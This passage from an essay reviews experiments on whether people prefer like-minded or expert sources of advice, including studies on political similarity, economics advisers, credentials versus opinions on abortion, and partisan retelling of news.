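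If participants in the original experiment had always adopted the answer they asked for, they would have been right about 67 per cent of the time. They would have reached 65 per cent by choosing sources at random, and 75 per cent by choosing an accurate source whenever one was available.

This is hard to defend as a reasonable use of prior beliefs. Each participant saw every source classify 20 shapes, and typically an accurate source got 16 right and a guesser got 10. Someone who knew that every source was right either 80 or 50 per cent of the time could finish by thinking the like-minded guesser as likely to be accurate as the accurate opponent only if they had started with odds of accuracy 4,096 times higher for the guesser. Participants would not have kept a perfect count of answers that flashed up among political statements, but poor memory alone would blur the differences between all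 four sources, without favouring the two that shared the participant's politics.

Marks and colleagues estimate that misjudged competence accounts for about 40 per cent of the effect of political similarity on whom people consulted. It seems to account for all of the effect on how often people changed their answers when a source disagreed with them. These estimates are less certain than the data on what people chose, because the researchers measured beliefs about competence but didn't manipulate them. The estimates suggest a *halo effect*, in which people who think well of someone in one respect tend to think well of them in other respects.

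Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Boorman and colleagues that found a related bias in judgments about financial assets. People gave others considerable credit for correct judgments they had agreed with, but hardly any for correct ones they had disagreed with. By the Bayesian argument about trust, a listener can reasonably think better of a source for agreeing while the answer is unknown, but once it is known, a correct judgment deserves credit whether or not the listener had agreed with it.

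### Choosing the adviser who agrees

When people know nothing about two advisers except their answers, they may have to judge competence by how far those answers agree with their own. *'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023) tested how 600 people in England and Wales made this judgement. Participants answered ten two-option economics questions and saw the answers of two computerised advisers. The "Expert" gave the answers on which academic economists broadly agreed. The "Populist" gave the most popular answers from an earlier survey of 120 people, only four of which were correct. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer the questions for them, and earned £3.15 if they chose the Expert and £1.05 if they chose the Populist.

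In the first group of 200, who got no feedback on their own answers, only 32.5 per cent chose the Expert. Members of this group earned £1.73 on average from their choice, compared with £2.10 for someone who tossed a coin. The two advisers differed on six questions, and on all six the Populist gave an answer that was popular but wrong. A typical participant agreed with the Populist on most of these, so choosing the adviser who agreed more often usually meant choosing the less accurate one. Among participants who agreed more often with one adviser than the other, 85 per cent chose that adviser.

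Most of these choices were reasonable given what people believed about their own answers. Alysandratos and colleagues calculated which adviser each person should have picked, based on their stated confidence in each answer, and it was the Expert in only 28.5 per cent of cases. The main error was in people's confidence. Across the whole experiment, 46 per cent of participants were more confident, on average, in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

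Another 200 participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly, which was usually enough to identify the Expert with certainty. Since the Expert was always right, a participant's score equalled the number of answers she shared with the Expert. If she got four right and matched one adviser four times and the other eight, the first was the Expert. Yet only 42 per cent of this group chose the Expert. Among the 113 who had agreed more often with the Populist, 39 per cent chose the Expert. Choosing the Populist was clearly an error, because no belief about economics could justify it once the score was known.

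A third group of 200 saw another person's answers and score, so they had no answers of their own to defend. Only 34 per cent of them chose the Expert, and most chose the adviser who agreed with the other person, so vanity doesn't seem to explain the preference.

Overconfidence seems to explain part of it, since people became somewhat more likely to choose the Expert after learning their own scores. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* supports this. In its studies, people revised their beliefs about economic issues no more in response to experts than to the public. They gave experts more weight after the researchers made them feel less knowledgeable, in some cases about an unrelated topic.

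### Credentials against opinions

In one study from *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 498 people read short biographies describing the qualifications of invented experts whose political views they didn't know. Long experience and a relevant degree each raised trust by a little over half a standard deviation. Weaker evidence of knowledge, such as a degree from a famous university or a large public following, raised it by 0.16 standard deviations or less.

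In a larger study, 1,776 people read a biography of the author of a best-selling book on abortion. The biography gave the author either a medical degree and a long record of research, or a degree in mechanical engineering and three years of studying the subject. It also described the author as pro-choice or pro-life, or did not mention the author's views. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

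| Author | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Engineer who shares the reader's view | 5.05 |
| Medical researcher, views unknown | 4.92 |
| Medical researcher who holds the opposite view | 4.01 |
| Engineer, views unknown | 3.98 |

The author's views had more than twice the effect of credentials (0.195 against 0.075, on a standard measure of how much of the variation each explains). The effect of views didn't differ detectably between pro-choice and pro-life readers, but it was stronger among people who were more certain of their views. Readers still trusted the better-qualified author more, whether or not they agreed with the author.

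Readers may have had good reason to trust the medical researcher less when he or she disagreed with them, since a committed author might select evidence, like the adviser in Che and Kartik's model. But readers also judged an author's academic background more relevant, and the time spent on the subject longer, when the author agreed with them. This was an error, because the biography gave them both facts, though it was much smaller than the effect on trust.

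The study measured trust in invented people, and participants faced no penalty for a wrong judgment. Most people also already hold firm opinions on abortion, and Güngör and colleagues suggest that expertise might prevail on less contested questions. In a separate survey of 208 people, participants did not rate an expert's politics as highly relevant, so what people say about how they choose sources may be a poor guide to what they do.

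### What a like-minded informant passes on

Choosing a source matters only if different sources leave the receiver knowing different things. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson (2019) tested this for political news by having participants read a Reuters article about the US economy in the first quarter of 2017, when Donald Trump had just taken office, and write a message about it for a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. The messages were much shorter and less precise than the article. Republicans wrote more positively about the economy and Democrats more negatively.

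In a second experiment, a nationally representative sample read either the article or one of these messages and then took a quiz. Those who read the article learned significantly more, except that people who read a message from a member of their own party who knew more than they did learned just as many facts. They still drew different conclusions from those who read the article. In a summary of the research, *Learning about politics from others gives you less information compared to the news* (2019), Carlson reports that the article made readers more pessimistic about the economy, while the messages didn't change people's opinions.

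This supports the economist Anthony Downs's old recommendation to rely on experts who share one's outlook. It doesn't settle what to do when no such expert is available, because the successful informants were both knowledgeable and like-minded. The recipients also didn't choose their informants or talk to them. The informants had no stake in what the recipients did, so much of the loss probably came from informants leaving things out rather than trying to mislead.

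### Why expertise wins in some experiments and similarity in others

The experiments differ in whether the source could gain by misleading people, and also in how people learned about its competence and what made it similar to them.

| Experiment | Could sources gain by misleading? | Evidence of competence | What similarity meant | What people overvalued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Yes | Number of readings, shown on screen | An assigned position on a scale | Expertise |
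| Montanari and Nunnari | No, but they were slanted | Stated error rates | A lean towards the likelier colour | Reliability |
| Marks and colleagues | No | Right and wrong answers, seen one by one | Real political opinions | Similarity |
| Alysandratos and colleagues | No | The advisers' answers and, for some, a score | The same answers | Agreement |
| Güngör and colleagues | Possibly | A biography | A real view on abortion | Similarity, in part |

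One explanation is that people rely on whichever quality of a source is easiest to judge. In the first two experiments, participants saw a number for how much each source knew, but needed several steps of reasoning to work out how a preference gap or a lean affected its advice. In the experiments with shapes and economics questions, they had to infer competence but could see at once who agreed with them. This would also help explain why people seek expertise in the laboratory but often don't find it elsewhere. Carlson mentions research suggesting that people tend to overestimate how much their peers know and that they feel uncomfortable discussing politics with those who know more.

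Güngör's biographies don't fit this explanation well, because they stated the credentials plainly and opinions still mattered more. This may be because the opinions were real. A voter whom an experimenter has placed at position 3 has no history with others there and no reason to like them, whereas political allies may seem more honest and competent even on tasks unrelated to politics. The existing experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the designs with the clearest numbers also used the most artificial preferences.

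These experiments also leave much of the theory untested. Ahn and colleagues confirmed that advice becomes less accurate as preferences diverge, and Montanari and Nunnari found that people often prefer a source that shares their lean when reliability is equal. But no participant chose between a friend with two anecdotes and a biased expert with a million, so the experiments don't show whether informational homophily occurs. They also don't show whether people prefer a source whose outlook they understand to a better-informed one whose outlook they don't, or whether a leader knows when a second advisor will make the first less honest.

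A more direct test would pay receivers for accuracy and pay some sources to push them in a known direction. Suppose the researchers then removed the sources' reward for misleading and changed nothing else. Receivers who had chosen like-minded sources because they expected better information from them should switch to the best-informed source, while those who simply liked or overrated people similar to themselves would keep their original choice.
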